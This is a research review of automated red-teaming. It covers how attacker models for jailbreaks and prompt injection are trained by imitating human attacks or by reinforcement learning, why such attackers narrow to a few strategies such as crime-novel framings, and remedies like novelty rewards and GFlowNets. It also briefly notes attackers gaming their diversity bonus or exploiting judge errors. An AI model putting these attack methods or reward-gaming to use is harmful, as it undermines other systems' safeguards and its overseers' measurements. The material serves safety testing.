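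Common ways of sampling from a model make rare strategies even rarer. The attacker in *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), for example, chooses each token only from the likeliest candidates that together make up 95% of the probability, which keeps the text coherent. But if an attack's first token determined its strategy, this rule would exclude strategies E and F however many attacks were generated, because A to D already account for 98% of human attempts.

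### Training on transcripts and prompting with examples

The most direct way to imitate human attackers is to fine-tune a language model on transcripts of their attacks, which Li and colleagues suggest as a use for their data. However, nobody appears to have trained an attacker only on unedited human attacks and then compared it, strategy by strategy, with the people it learned from. The claim that an imitator inherits the human skew therefore rests more on the mathematics above than on experiments.

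Several well-known attackers use the imitation objective, but they imitate machines rather than humans. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), a model first writes a large number of test questions without any examples. The researchers keep the ones that make the target fail and fine-tune the model on them, with a single pass through the data to preserve diversity. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models* (2024), the attacker first searches for effective prompts using a form of reinforcement learning. A fresh copy of the original model then learns to imitate the best prompts found. The same formulas apply in both cases, but h now describes a machine's discoveries. Any narrowness in an imitator comes from the record it imitates, whether humans or machines produced it.

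A tester can also put a few examples in the attacker model's prompt without changing its weights. The 2022 work also does this, drawing a new random handful of failing questions for each attack so that the results vary more. Prompting lets the tester control how often the model sees each example, which fine-tuning on a raw record doesn't. If F is somewhere in the record, the tester can show it to the model as often as A. But a handful of examples may not teach the model much about attacking. Beutel and colleagues prompted an attacker with a single example, and its attacks were diverse but nearly useless.

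### Recombining human tactics

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere, breaks human attacks into tactics and combines them in new ways. The attacks come from two public logs of ordinary chatbot conversations, whose users had not been asked to attack anything. The researchers kept prompts from conversations that a moderation filter had flagged if the prompts also drew a harmful reply from a lightly trained model. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then labeled all 16,854 prompts and proposed further tactics. This produced 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters with similar descriptions.

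These clusters are finer than most lists of strategies. For example, opening with a content warning and presenting harmful content as humor count as different tactics. Clustered individually, the two logs gave 2,526 and 3,903 clusters, and the combined total is only about 12% below their sum. Either users of the two services shared surprisingly few tactics, or the clustering often puts variants of one tactic into separate clusters. The average prompt contains more than six tactics, which makes near-duplicates likely.

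To write an attack, the system draws several tactics from the pool and asks a language model to apply them to a harmful request. Two filters then discard attacks that drift off topic or look harmless. The pool's 5,688 clusters can be paired in about 16 million ways, and the people in the logs cannot have tried most of them.

The researchers compared the system with PAIR, a search-based attacker that uses a language model to keep revising an attack based on the target's replies. Besides the usual attack success rate, they measured how often a method could find several distinct attacks for the same goal. The third column below averages the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five distinct attacks within 30 tries.

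| Target and method | Attack success rate (share of goals) | Finding 1–5 distinct attacks | Tactic clusters in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1% | 55 |
| Vicuna-7B, PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% | 27 |
| GPT-4, WildTeaming | 79.9% | 60.1% | 39 |
| GPT-4, PAIR | 78.6% | 44.9% | 29 |

WildTeaming and PAIR are about equally good at finding one attack per goal, but WildTeaming is clearly better at finding several. This is partly because WildTeaming can draw new tactics for each attempt, while PAIR tends to build on its last one. The count of tactic clusters is better evidence that human material adds variety. Average similarity over all successful attacks hardly differs between the methods (0.527 and 0.530 for Vicuna-7B), which is another case where embeddings don't capture a difference in strategy.

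Like a fine-tuned imitator, WildTeaming doesn't learn from the target's replies. The difference is that the tester decides how often each tactic appears. In the six-strategy example, a system that chose among the recorded strategies with equal probability would use F in one attack out of six, but only if F had been recorded. A record of 1,000 attempts would probably not contain F, while one as large as the second Gray Swan competition's would contain it about 27 times. For this kind of attacker, a larger record helps mainly by adding rare strategies to the list.

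### Expanding human seeds

Seed2Harvest applies a similar idea to models that generate images. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) started from a crowdsourcing challenge in which people wrote innocent-looking prompts that led to unsafe pictures. The challenge produced 3,748 distinct prompts, with eight times as many in the sexual category as in the hate category. The researchers picked 250 from each of four categories, drawing on as many participants as possible. They also derived seven strategies from the participants' notes, including coded language, negation and vagueness.

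Four language models then rewrote each of the 1,000 seeds using each strategy, five times per model. A clustering step kept four dissimilar candidates from the 20 for each combination of seed and strategy. That should have given 28,000 prompts, but the models refused to rewrite some of the most sensitive seeds, which left 27,650.

This procedure removes two kinds of skew by design. It gives every category the same number of seeds and every strategy nearly the same number of prompts, including double meanings and references to particular demographic groups, which people had seldom used. It also supplies prompts for the four combinations that the researchers had marked as not covered by the human prompts, among them coded language aimed at stereotypes.

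The expanded prompts worked about as well as the seed prompts. Three automatic image classifiers judged 31%, 36% and 12% of the images unsafe. The expanded set was also much more diverse by the researchers' main measure, place names, with 535 distinct locations compared with 58 in the seeds. Entropy rose from 5.28 to 7.48. If these are entropies over locations in bits, as seems likely from their size, the effective number of locations rose from about 39 to about 179.

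Some of that increase is automatic, because the expanded set is almost 28 times as large and one of the seven strategies is to swap one place for another. Drawing 1,000 prompts at random from the expanded set would give a fairer comparison. Adding places can expose more biases in an image model, but the number of strategies stayed at seven. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026), the version published the following year, reports similar results on three datasets, with success comparable to that of human prompts and about 20 times the geographic and demographic coverage on average.

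The researchers also ran the expansion with only the seeds and with only the strategies. They found that using both gave more consistent and comprehensive coverage than using either alone. The seeds apparently contain something that a written description of a strategy leaves out.

### Imitation as a warm start

Many recent attackers use imitation only as a first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues tested how much this stage contributes. They took prompts from WildTeaming, removed those that were very long or had strayed from their goal, and used clustering to pick 2,000 varied ones. They gave these as examples to a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wrote 2,000 new attacks on other goals, each with a short plan explaining its strategy. They then fine-tuned the same model on these attacks and plans before training it with reinforcement learning. A second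 version, called Zero, skipped the fine-tuning but went through the same later stages.

| Version | Attack success rate (share of goals, mean of eight targets) | Diversity score (mean of eight targets) |
|---|---|---|
| With imitation | 65% | 0.975 |
| Without imitation (Zero) | 56% | 0.864 |

The version with imitation was more diverse against all eight targets and more successful against seven. Guo and colleagues conclude that without prior knowledge of jailbreaks, reinforcement learning tends to settle on whatever works first. These results suggest that even a little imitation can broaden what an attacker does. But the diversity score combines word overlap and embedding distance, so a higher score could mean that the attacker used more strategies or just that it varied its wording and scenarios.

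The experiment also doesn't test imitation of people, because the 2,000 attacks are machine-written versions of human attacks on different goals. They were also selected for variety, which would have reduced the skew in the human attacks. Raw transcripts might have given a worse result, or a better one if the rewriting lost something useful.

Fine-tuning also has effects unrelated to human strategies. Models with safety training often refuse to write attacks, which leaves reinforcement learning with few successes to build on. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) says its first stage of fine-tuning is meant to loosen the attacker's safety constraints and teach it the required output format. The warm start in *MJ* (2026) needs no human examples. The researchers get the attacker to comply by writing the beginning of its answer, then fine-tune it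 on a filtered selection of its own outputs.

A warm start of that kind would have been a useful third version in Guo and colleagues' experiment. It would have dealt with the refusals and the format without showing the attacker any human strategy, so they could have attributed any remaining advantage of the WildTeaming examples to the content of those examples.

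## Why do attackers trained by reinforcement learning repeat themselves?

An imitator rarely uses strategy F, because people rarely use it and the imitator's training objective doesn't depend on how well F works. Reinforcement learning rewards attacks that succeed, so it could turn a technique that people try once in 10,000 attempts into the one the attacker uses most. More often, the attacker finds something that works and repeats it over and over.

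### The best attacker under the usual objective

Let p(x) be the probability that the starting model writes the attack x, π(x) the probability that the trained attacker writes it, and r(x) its expected reward, which here is the probability that the judge marks it as successful. The usual objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

J(π) = Σ_x π(x) · r(x) − β · KL(π ‖ p).

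The number β sets the weight of the penalty. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in imitation, so it penalizes dropping a common strategy much less. For an imitator, cutting strategy A from half of all attacks to one in a billion gave a divergence of about 9.7. Here the same cut gives only ln 2, or 0.69, which the objective then multiplies by β.

To find the best π, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to one, and sets the derivative with respect to each π(x) to zero:

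r(x) − β · [ln(π(x) / p(x)) + 1] + λ = 0.

So ln π(x) equals ln p(x) + r(x)/β plus a constant, which gives

π*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution and that control theorists derived it in the 2000s.

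In the six-strategy example, take the human shares as p and the success rates as r. The best attacker then depends heavily on β:

| Strategy | Success rate | Human mix | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 9.5% | 0.05% | practically 0 |
| B | 20% | 25% | 12.9% | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| C | 30% | 15% | 21.0% | 0.8% | practically 0 |
| D | 40% | 8% | 30.4% | 3.3% | practically 0 |
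| E | 50% | 1.99% | 20.6% | 6.0% | practically 0 |
| F | 90% | 0.01% | 5.6% | 89.7% | over 99.999% |
| Attack success rate (share of attacks) | | 18.7% | 37.4% | 85.3% | 90.0% |
| Effective number of strategies | | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

With β = 0.1, the attacker's strategies are more diverse than those of the people it initially imitated, and it succeeds twice as often, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to make an attacker less diverse. The attacker starts to repeat itself when β is small compared with the gaps between strategies' success rates, because training multiplies the ratio of two strategies' probabilities by exp((difference in r)/β). *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that under commonly used settings, even perfectly optimizing the objective would produce a model with a single kind of output.

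*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, the optimum gives every output a probability above zero if the starting model does. This seems to show that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but the last column also meets that standard, and A's probability there is only about two in 100 trillion.

A larger β may reduce repetition, but it also limits how much the attacker can improve. The starting model is usually a general-purpose model with little skill at attacking, and *PISmith* (2026), which trains an attacker to write prompt injections, argues that the penalty keeps the attacker too close to that model. *PISmith* replaces the penalty with a bonus for randomness.

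### When attacks within a strategy differ

The table assumes that all attacks using the same strategy are equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that one A attack in ten always works and the other nine never do, and likewise for the other strategies. All working attacks then have the same reward, and as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, training doesn't change the relative probabilities of equally rewarded outputs from those in the starting model. With a small β, the best attacker reproduces the human mix of successful attacks, in which F has a share of 0.05%, and lowering β further doesn't increase that share.

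This would at least preserve the diversity of the human successes. But a real model probably can't represent that mix exactly, and some of its attacks will fail. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how such failures can lead training to favor a narrow attacker over a broad one. If the broad attacker fails 5% of the time and the narrow one, which sticks to attacks it can write reliably, fails 1% of the time, the narrow one gets 0.04 more reward. It therefore scores higher on the objective unless its divergence from the starting model is larger by more than 0.04/β. With β = 0.005, that threshold is 8, roughly the divergence added by keeping only one three-thousandth of a broad repertoire.

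Real attacks presumably lie between the two cases. Some wordings of a strategy work better than others, and the target's random sampling means few attacks always work or always fail.

### How GRPO updates an attacker

Many recent attackers train with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Older methods often train a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops this model and compares each output with others written for the same prompt, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. For an attacker, one update works like this:

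1. The attacker writes a group of G attacks on the same goal.
2. The target responds to each attack, and the judge returns a reward r_i, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure in the simplest version.
3. The algorithm computes each attack's advantage, A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ, where r̄ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation.
4. The update makes the tokens of attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those of attacks with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved a set amount, often 20%, in the favored direction.
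5. A KL penalty with weight β pulls the attacker back toward the starting model.
6. The updated attacker writes new groups, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose 4 of 16 attacks succeed. Three of them wrap the request in a crime novel, and the fourth uses a strategy the attacker has never tried. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The new strategy gets the same advantage as each crime novel, so the update reinforces the features the three crime novels share about three times as strongly as the new strategy. If the new strategy had failed, the update would have made it less likely, as it does for any other failure.

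A lone success in a group of 16 gets a larger advantage, 3.87. But it earns this for succeeding where the other attempts failed, and an attack framed as a crime novel would earn it too. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, and as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, only the KL penalty affects the weights. So once an attacker has a framing that always works on a goal, the reward doesn't train it to look for another.

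Dividing by σ also weakens the penalty, so GRPO behaves roughly like the plain objective with β replaced by σ · β. For rewards of 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5, and it shrinks toward zero as the attacker's success rate approaches 100%. At the human success rate of 18.7%, a nominal β of 0.1 acts like about 0.04, which, judging by the table, is already low enough for F to take over.

F can only take over, though, if the attacker writes it. The formula for π* compares all attacks at once, while GRPO sees only those in its groups. Suppose an attacker starts from the human mix and writes 1,536 attacks per update, as in one of the experiments below. Its first batch would contain about 123 uses of D and 31 of E, but it would have only a 14% chance of containing a single F. Training would meanwhile strengthen D and E, possibly leaving F even rarer than before. If F never comes up, the attacker may settle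 on E, or on D if that takes hold first. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, describe this pattern in models that solve reasoning problems: GRPO reinforces the first high-reward solution it finds, and the model stops exploring alternatives. (Whether longer training could ever reach strategies that the starting model practically never writes is a separate and disputed question.)

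Even an attacker that sampled every strategy would narrow as it trained. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure to maximizing expected reward and argues that a KL penalty only counteracts it, without removing it. In an idealized version of training without a penalty, the mix of strategies after training time t is proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x) · t), which is the formula for π* with t in place of 1/β. The columns of the table can therefore also be read as stages of one long run, in which D is the most common strategy for a while before F overtakes it.

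Huang, Xu and Li (2026) go further in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, proving that GRPO itself and two of its variants will, with high probability, put nearly all of the model's probability on one strategy. The proof makes assumptions about the learning rate and output length. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent this when the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to the penalty's weight, β. They studied mathematics and coding problems, and by "strategy" they mean a set of solutions that training strengthens or weakens together, which needn't match what a red teamer would call a strategy. Their theory also predicts that accuracy eventually crashes, but the attackers described below kept succeeding as their attacks became less varied.

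### Early reports

Researchers noticed this repetition as soon as they trained attackers with reinforcement learning. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues trained an attacker to write questions that would make a 280-billion-parameter chatbot give offensive replies. They added a KL penalty to stop the attacker from collapsing to a single high-reward question, and tried three strengths. Before training, 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply. With the weakest penalty, this rose to more than 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well. With the strongest penalty, the questions were more varied but drew fewer offensive replies, and they were about as varied and effective as questions written by paid human adversaries.

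*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) tested removing the extra reward its attackers normally earned for writing prompts that differed from the others in the same batch. Without it, the attackers seeking toxic outputs and those seeking untrue outputs both ended up writing very narrow sets of prompts. Some of the prompts against the older model GPT-2-XL were just a few words repeated in varying order.

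### AdvGRPO and the crime novels

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft describe a modern version in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their method, AdvGRPO, trains attackers with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list. In one mode, the target is a fixed GPT-4.1. In the other, the attacker and a smaller target model take turns training, switching every ten steps. A second copy of GPT-4.1 acts as judge during training, and a separate classifier scores the final results.

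The reward covers the quality of the attack as well as its success. One score measures how relevant, harmful and detailed the target's response is. Another measures whether the attack is coherent, stays on its goal and follows the strategy in the attacker's instructions. Attackers that reason before they write receive a third score for their reasoning. The researchers normalize each score separately within its group so that none dominates the others.

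Training made the attackers very effective. Against GPT-4.1, the share of goals on which the 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded rose from 23.3% to 79.1% with single messages and from 59.1% to 90.0% with conversations. Its conversational attacks also succeeded on 82–93% of goals against three models not used in its training.

But the attacker kept returning to the same few framings, mostly thrillers and crime novels. To see whether more randomness would help, the researchers trained three single-message attackers for 200 steps each. One was trained without changes, one earned a bonus when its word choices became too predictable, and one used a method called OPEFO, which rebalances the training update to keep randomness steady. The bonus made the settings more varied, but the attacks still relied on fictional or professional framings. It also cut the attack success rate, apparently measured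 as a share of attacks, from 83.9% to 73.4%, and a slightly larger bonus made the attacks incoherent. OPEFO barely changed the success rate or the attacker's use of crime novels. The researchers conclude that the attacker settles on a few strategies, and that adding randomness to individual word choices doesn't prevent this.

The study gives no diversity scores for the untrained attacker, so the claim that diversity fell during training is based on the attacker's word choices becoming less random and on reading the attacks. The reward also included a score for following the strategy in the instructions, which may have caused some of the repetition. The researchers suggest training with several different instructions but didn't try it.

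Training a target against narrow attacks may also protect it poorly against other kinds. When a target was trained alongside the 14-billion-parameter attacker, the attack success rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on one standard benchmark, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of older jailbreaks written by people. The researchers think the attacker's narrowness could explain the difference, though they didn't test this by training a target against more diverse attacks.

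### Measuring the loss over a whole run

Two November 2026 studies by Chris Tava supply the missing starting point. In the first, Tava tried to reproduce the narrowing with openly available models. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was the attacker, the small model Phi-4-mini was the target, and one classifier was the judge. The attacker was rewarded only for success, with β = 0.005. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 goals and updated its weights, then repeated both steps. The target then trained to refuse some of the attacks that had worked. Three runs with different random seeds each completed 12 rounds, for a total of 110,592 attacks.

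To track diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other goals after every update. Write d_b(u) for the mean embedding distance between the valid attacks on goal b after u updates. Attack diversity retention is

ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0),

the share of the untrained attacker's spread that remains. Since it compares only attacks on the same goal, a varied list of goals can't inflate it.

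After 24 updates, the three runs retained 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of their initial spread. Longer attacks explain only part of this loss, as noted earlier. Two runs first became more diverse, one reaching 1.66 times its initial spread after its second update, and the lasting drop came only in the second half of training. Over the same 24 updates, the share of goals on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

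The mix of strategies also changed. At the start of training, the attacker succeeded mostly by asking for the harmful content in another format, such as a summary or code. Across the three runs, fiction and hypotheticals rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% by the end. But the effective number of strategy families, pooled across runs, fell only from about 3.8 to 3.0, and the runs differed a lot. Fiction and hypotheticals made up 79% of successes at the end of the first run but only 32% at the end of the third, even though both runs had lost nearly the same share of their spread. Much of the loss of spread must therefore have happened within families, as the attacker wrote increasingly similar versions of each approach.

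Tava had decided in advance to count diversity as reduced only if ADR and its whole confidence interval were below 0.75 and the attacks were still effective. All three runs failed this test at both earlier checks and passed it at the end. However, Tava decided when to stop partly for budget reasons and after seeing that the latest values were below 0.75, so the intervals are probably somewhat too optimistic. Because the study had no comparison group, it also couldn't show whether the narrowing came from the reward, the target's training or something else in the loop.

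### Where does the narrowing start?

In the second study, Tava ran three versions of the experiment from the same seed, for 24 updates each. One repeated the original design, one kept the target frozen, and one halved the attacker's learning rate. The success rates below are the percentage of attacks on the 26 test goals that succeeded, always against the untrained target.

| | Target also trains | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
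|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Attack success rate after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attack success rate after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed sooner against a frozen target than against one being trained, and both versions ended near 0.5. Training the target seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it. If the attacker had narrowed because the target kept closing off its other options, freezing the target should have helped.

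The gap at 12 updates may overstate the delay. The three runs from the first study, which also trained the target, were at 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at that point, so 0.891 was unusually high. The frozen run was still well below all four runs that trained the target, but it had made two very large updates at the beginning, which could have given it a head start.

Halving the learning rate preserved more diversity, but partly because the attacker learned less. At success rates between 40% and 60%, the attacker with the halved rate was less diverse than the attacker in the original design (0.71 to 0.75, compared with 0.87 to 0.93), although each figure averages at most four checkpoints.

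Tava weighed six possible causes against the records:

| Possible cause | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The target adapts and blocks other attacks | Attacks narrowed sooner against a frozen target | Affects the timing, but isn't needed |
| Some attacks simply work better | Attacks resembling earlier successes succeeded 10–15 percentage points more often | Present in all three versions, origin unknown |
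| The reward reinforces what worked | Successful attacks were narrower than all valid attacks from the first update on | Fits the records, but the causal link is untested |
| The cap on attacks per update skews the selection | The selected attacks were as varied as the full set | Ruled out |
| A few oversized updates do the damage | The attacker with half the learning rate made only small updates until late and still lost 30% | Ruled out as the main cause |
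| The measure itself misleads | Adjusting for length raised the final ADR by 0.05 to 0.14 | Explains part of the fall |

The second and third causes would work together. When some kinds of attack succeed more often than others, the reward keeps pushing the attacker toward them. Successful attacks were more alike than the full set of valid attacks after all 72 updates of the first three runs. In the three new runs, the average distance between successful attacks was 70–93% of the average distance between all valid attacks.

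The clearest sign of repetition was in how the attacks began. In the last four updates of the original design, 83–88% of the training attacks opened with the same four words. Yet a measure of word overlap stayed within 4% of its starting value throughout. That isn't surprising, because a shared four-word opening contains only two runs of three words. Two 50-word attacks with nothing else in common would have a three-word distance of about 0.98, where 1 means they share no three-word runs.

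Late in that run, the attacker had nearly abandoned other openings even though they still worked. Attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time, and the rest succeeded 52% of the time. The formula for π* predicts this kind of behavior. With β = 0.005, a gap of ten percentage points in success rate multiplies the odds of the better attack over the worse one by e^20, or nearly half a billion, even before GRPO's scaling weakens the penalty further.

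Nobody has observed the reinforcement step directly. That would require measuring the probability of a fixed set of attacks before and after an update, which Tava didn't do. The indirect evidence is mixed. If the reward drives the shift, strategy families that are overrepresented among successes should grow in the next batch. The correlation between overrepresentation and growth was close to zero in the three earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01), but 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30 in the new runs. The family labels may be too coarse to show the effect, since in one of the earlier runs the attacks within each family converged while the mix of families became more even.

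The experiment also can't explain why some attacks score higher than others. The target might be weaker against them, or the judge might be too generous to them, in which case the attacker would have learned to exploit the judge's errors. Tava used one judge with no human checks, measured all distances with one encoder, and ran each version only once. Chance differences between runs are large early on. The first two versions had identical settings until after the second update, yet by then they already differed by 0.16. I would therefore put more weight on the fact that all six runs narrowed than on the exact differences between the versions.

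 Both studies also cover only single-message jailbreaks and one pairing of attacker and target.

Research on prompt injection offers some independent support. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that two GRPO-trained attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, kept rediscovering similar strategies, such as claiming that the user's task was already complete. Both methods try to prevent repetition, but their countermeasures act on wording, word-level randomness or embedding distance, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing. During training against a small Qwen model, PISmith succeeded in 69% of its attempts and RL-Hammer in 33%. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each attacker's successes and tested both copies with attacks that neither had seen. Under the strongest of these, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks failed 47.5% of the time and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's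 failed 27.5% of the time, so PISmith's attacks were less useful as training data despite its higher success rate.

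## What keeps a reinforcement-learning attacker diverse?

RL-Hammer and PISmith gave their attackers bonuses for varied attacks, but the attacks were still repetitive. He and colleagues report that RL-Hammer's attacker earned its bonus by changing capitalization, rewording sentences and adding irrelevant text at the start, while keeping the same strategy. PISmith's bonus for randomness shrinks once its attacks start to succeed, which is when an attacker is most likely to settle on one approach.

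For each remedy below, it matters whether the attacker must find a new strategy to earn the extra reward or can earn it with new wording alone.

### Rewarding novelty

Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues introduced curiosity-driven red teaming in 2024. It adds a bonus for attacks that differ from the attacker's earlier ones. A simple version of the reward is

R(x) = r(x) + λ · [1 − mean similarity of x to earlier attacks],

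where r(x) is the reward for success and λ sets the weight of the bonus. If the attacker keeps repeating an attack, similar ones pile up in its history and the bonus shrinks, which gives it a reason to move on.

The method did poorly as a baseline in later studies. In Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, it raised the mean embedding distance between attacks only from 0.02 to 0.08, and the attacks still looked fairly uniform to a human reader. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 96% to 69% and varied enormously among the three attackers they trained. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) found that a novelty bonus gave fairly high embedding distances, but the attacks stayed within a few categories of harm. In both studies the researchers were comparing it with their own method, so a carefully tuned version might do better.

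The similarity figures from Song and colleagues suggest why the bonus does so little to diversify strategies. An attacker that can choose its own topics gains about five times as much novelty from a new topic as from a new strategy. Rewording also earns some of the bonus and is less risky than abandoning a strategy that works.

### Giving the attacker separate goals

One response is to stop the attacker from choosing its own topics. In Beutel and colleagues' method, a language model first writes a varied list of goals, each with a question for the judge. If the goal is to make the target recommend daily exercise, the question is whether the response recommends it. These questions made it possible to train an attacker on prompt injections. No general classifier would work for those, because advice to exercise is a failure only if the user asked for something else.

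The attacker also sees a simple example attack for each goal and earns reward for staying close to it. The examples differ from each other, so this helps keep attacks on different goals apart. The attacker then makes several attempts at the same goal, with its earlier attempts in view. From the second attempt on, the reward includes

R_div(x) = 1 − max_t sim(φ_style(x_t), φ_style(x)),

where x_t is an earlier attempt and φ_style is the embedding without the directions that encode the goals. The total reward multiplies this term by the scores for success and length. With a product, an original attack that fails earns almost nothing, and so does a successful copy.

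The jailbreak results show what each part added:

| Attacker | Style diversity | Attack success rate (share of attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity bonus | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals and examples | 0.31 | 89% |
| Also rewarded for differing from earlier attempts | 0.38 | 86% |
| Also rewarded, but only for differences in style | 0.48 | 79% |

The evidence for the style reward is weaker on prompt injections. Style diversity was 0.62 with the reward and 0.56 with only separate goals and examples, a small gap given how much diversity varied between attackers trained with the same method.

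The goals themselves also had less effect than one might expect. In the jailbreak experiments, half the success reward came from a general moderation classifier, and the attackers mostly optimized for that half. The attacker with only separate goals and examples met its specific goal in 15% of attacks, and the two that made repeated attempts did so in only 3%. When the researchers removed parts of the reward, they found that the examples contributed more to diversity than the goal-specific questions did.

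"Style" here means whatever remains of an embedding after the topic is removed, which includes tone, format and persona as well as strategy. An attacker would therefore earn some of the reward by putting a new narrator in the same kind of story. The method removes the easiest way to appear diverse, which is to change the topic, but the attacker can still earn reward by changing the wording.

Padmakumar and colleagues, at NVIDIA, extended the use of separate goals in April 2026, aiming for a general-purpose attacker that could pursue any goal described to it, including goals absent from its training. For each goal, a large model wrote specific examples and about 20 ways to disguise the request. Each instruction to the attacker combined a goal, an example and a disguise. Much of the variety in strategy therefore came from the instructions rather than the reward.

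Training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, raised the success rate of the attacker, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goals it had trained on and from 21% to 29% on others. But reinforcement learning did not by itself improve diversity. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to be more diverse, so there was no simple trade-off.

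The researchers then added a reward for low average similarity to a fixed set of attacks written by the untrained model. In one set-up, this slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on new goals, and the successful attacks became more diverse than the untrained model's. In the set-up that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed, and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. Each result comes from a single run. The researchers weighted the two rewards equally and think that further tuning might prevent the collapse.

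Even where the diversity reward helped, the researchers couldn't identify anything new when they read the attacks. A fixed reference set is also easy to exploit, because once the attacker finds an attack unlike anything in the set, it can repeat that attack indefinitely without losing any of the bonus.

### Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, change the training objective itself. An ordinary attacker learns to maximize its expected reward, which favors the best attack over all others. A GFlowNet attacker learns to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward R(x):

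π(x) = R(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. An attack with a reward of 0.9 should then appear three times as often as one with a reward of 0.3, without replacing it. The usual loss for a single attack is

L(x) = [ln Z + ln π(x) − ln R(x)]²,

which is zero when the probability is exactly right. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts, so training has to estimate Z along the way. The loss also works on stored attacks, which lets the attacker keep learning from older discoveries.

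Suppose every strategy in the six-strategy example had the same number of possible wordings and the reward were just the success rate. A perfect GFlowNet attacker would then use F in 37.5% of its attacks and A in about 4%. Its effective number of strategies would be 4.9 and 57% of its attacks would succeed, which would be an excellent result for a red team.

The proportionality applies to individual texts, though, and in practice some strategies can be worded in many more ways than others. If one strategy works in a hundred times as many wordings as another, it gets a hundred times the share of attempts. An attacker could therefore follow the objective perfectly and still spend nearly all its attempts rewording one strategy.

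The usual GFlowNet reward creates a second problem. Yun and colleagues describe it as R(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where p(x) is the starting model's probability of writing the attack x. With this reward, the GFlowNet's ideal distribution is identical to π*, the best attacker under the usual objective with a KL penalty. The GFlowNet loss may help training get closer to π*, but π* is itself narrow when β is small.

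*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) makes three changes. The first removes Z, because poor estimates of it make training unstable. The new loss compares two attacks at a time:

L(x₁, x₂) = [ln(π(x₁) / π(x₂)) − ln(R(x₁) / R(x₂))]².

If this is zero for every pair, ln π(x) − ln R(x) is the same for all attacks, so the probabilities are again proportional to the rewards. The second change is to skip pairs with nearly equal rewards, since most of the difference between them is noise. The third replaces the pull toward the starting model with a fluency check. An attack gets no reward if its least likely tokens are too improbable under a reference model. The check is meant to exclude gibberish without favoring the kinds of attacks the starting model already writes.

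The researchers trained several attackers against a small Qwen model and sorted the successes among 1,024 attacks from each into clusters of similar texts:

| Attacker | Attack success rate (share of attacks) | Clusters of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 92% | 3 |
| With a curiosity bonus | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

The largest gain seems to come from the fluency check. With the original loss, replacing the pull toward the starting model with this check raised the number of clusters from 14 to 67. Switching to the pairwise loss raised it to 108, and also skipping noisy pairs raised it to 121. With neither the pull nor the check, the attacker drifted into gibberish and found no successful attacks.

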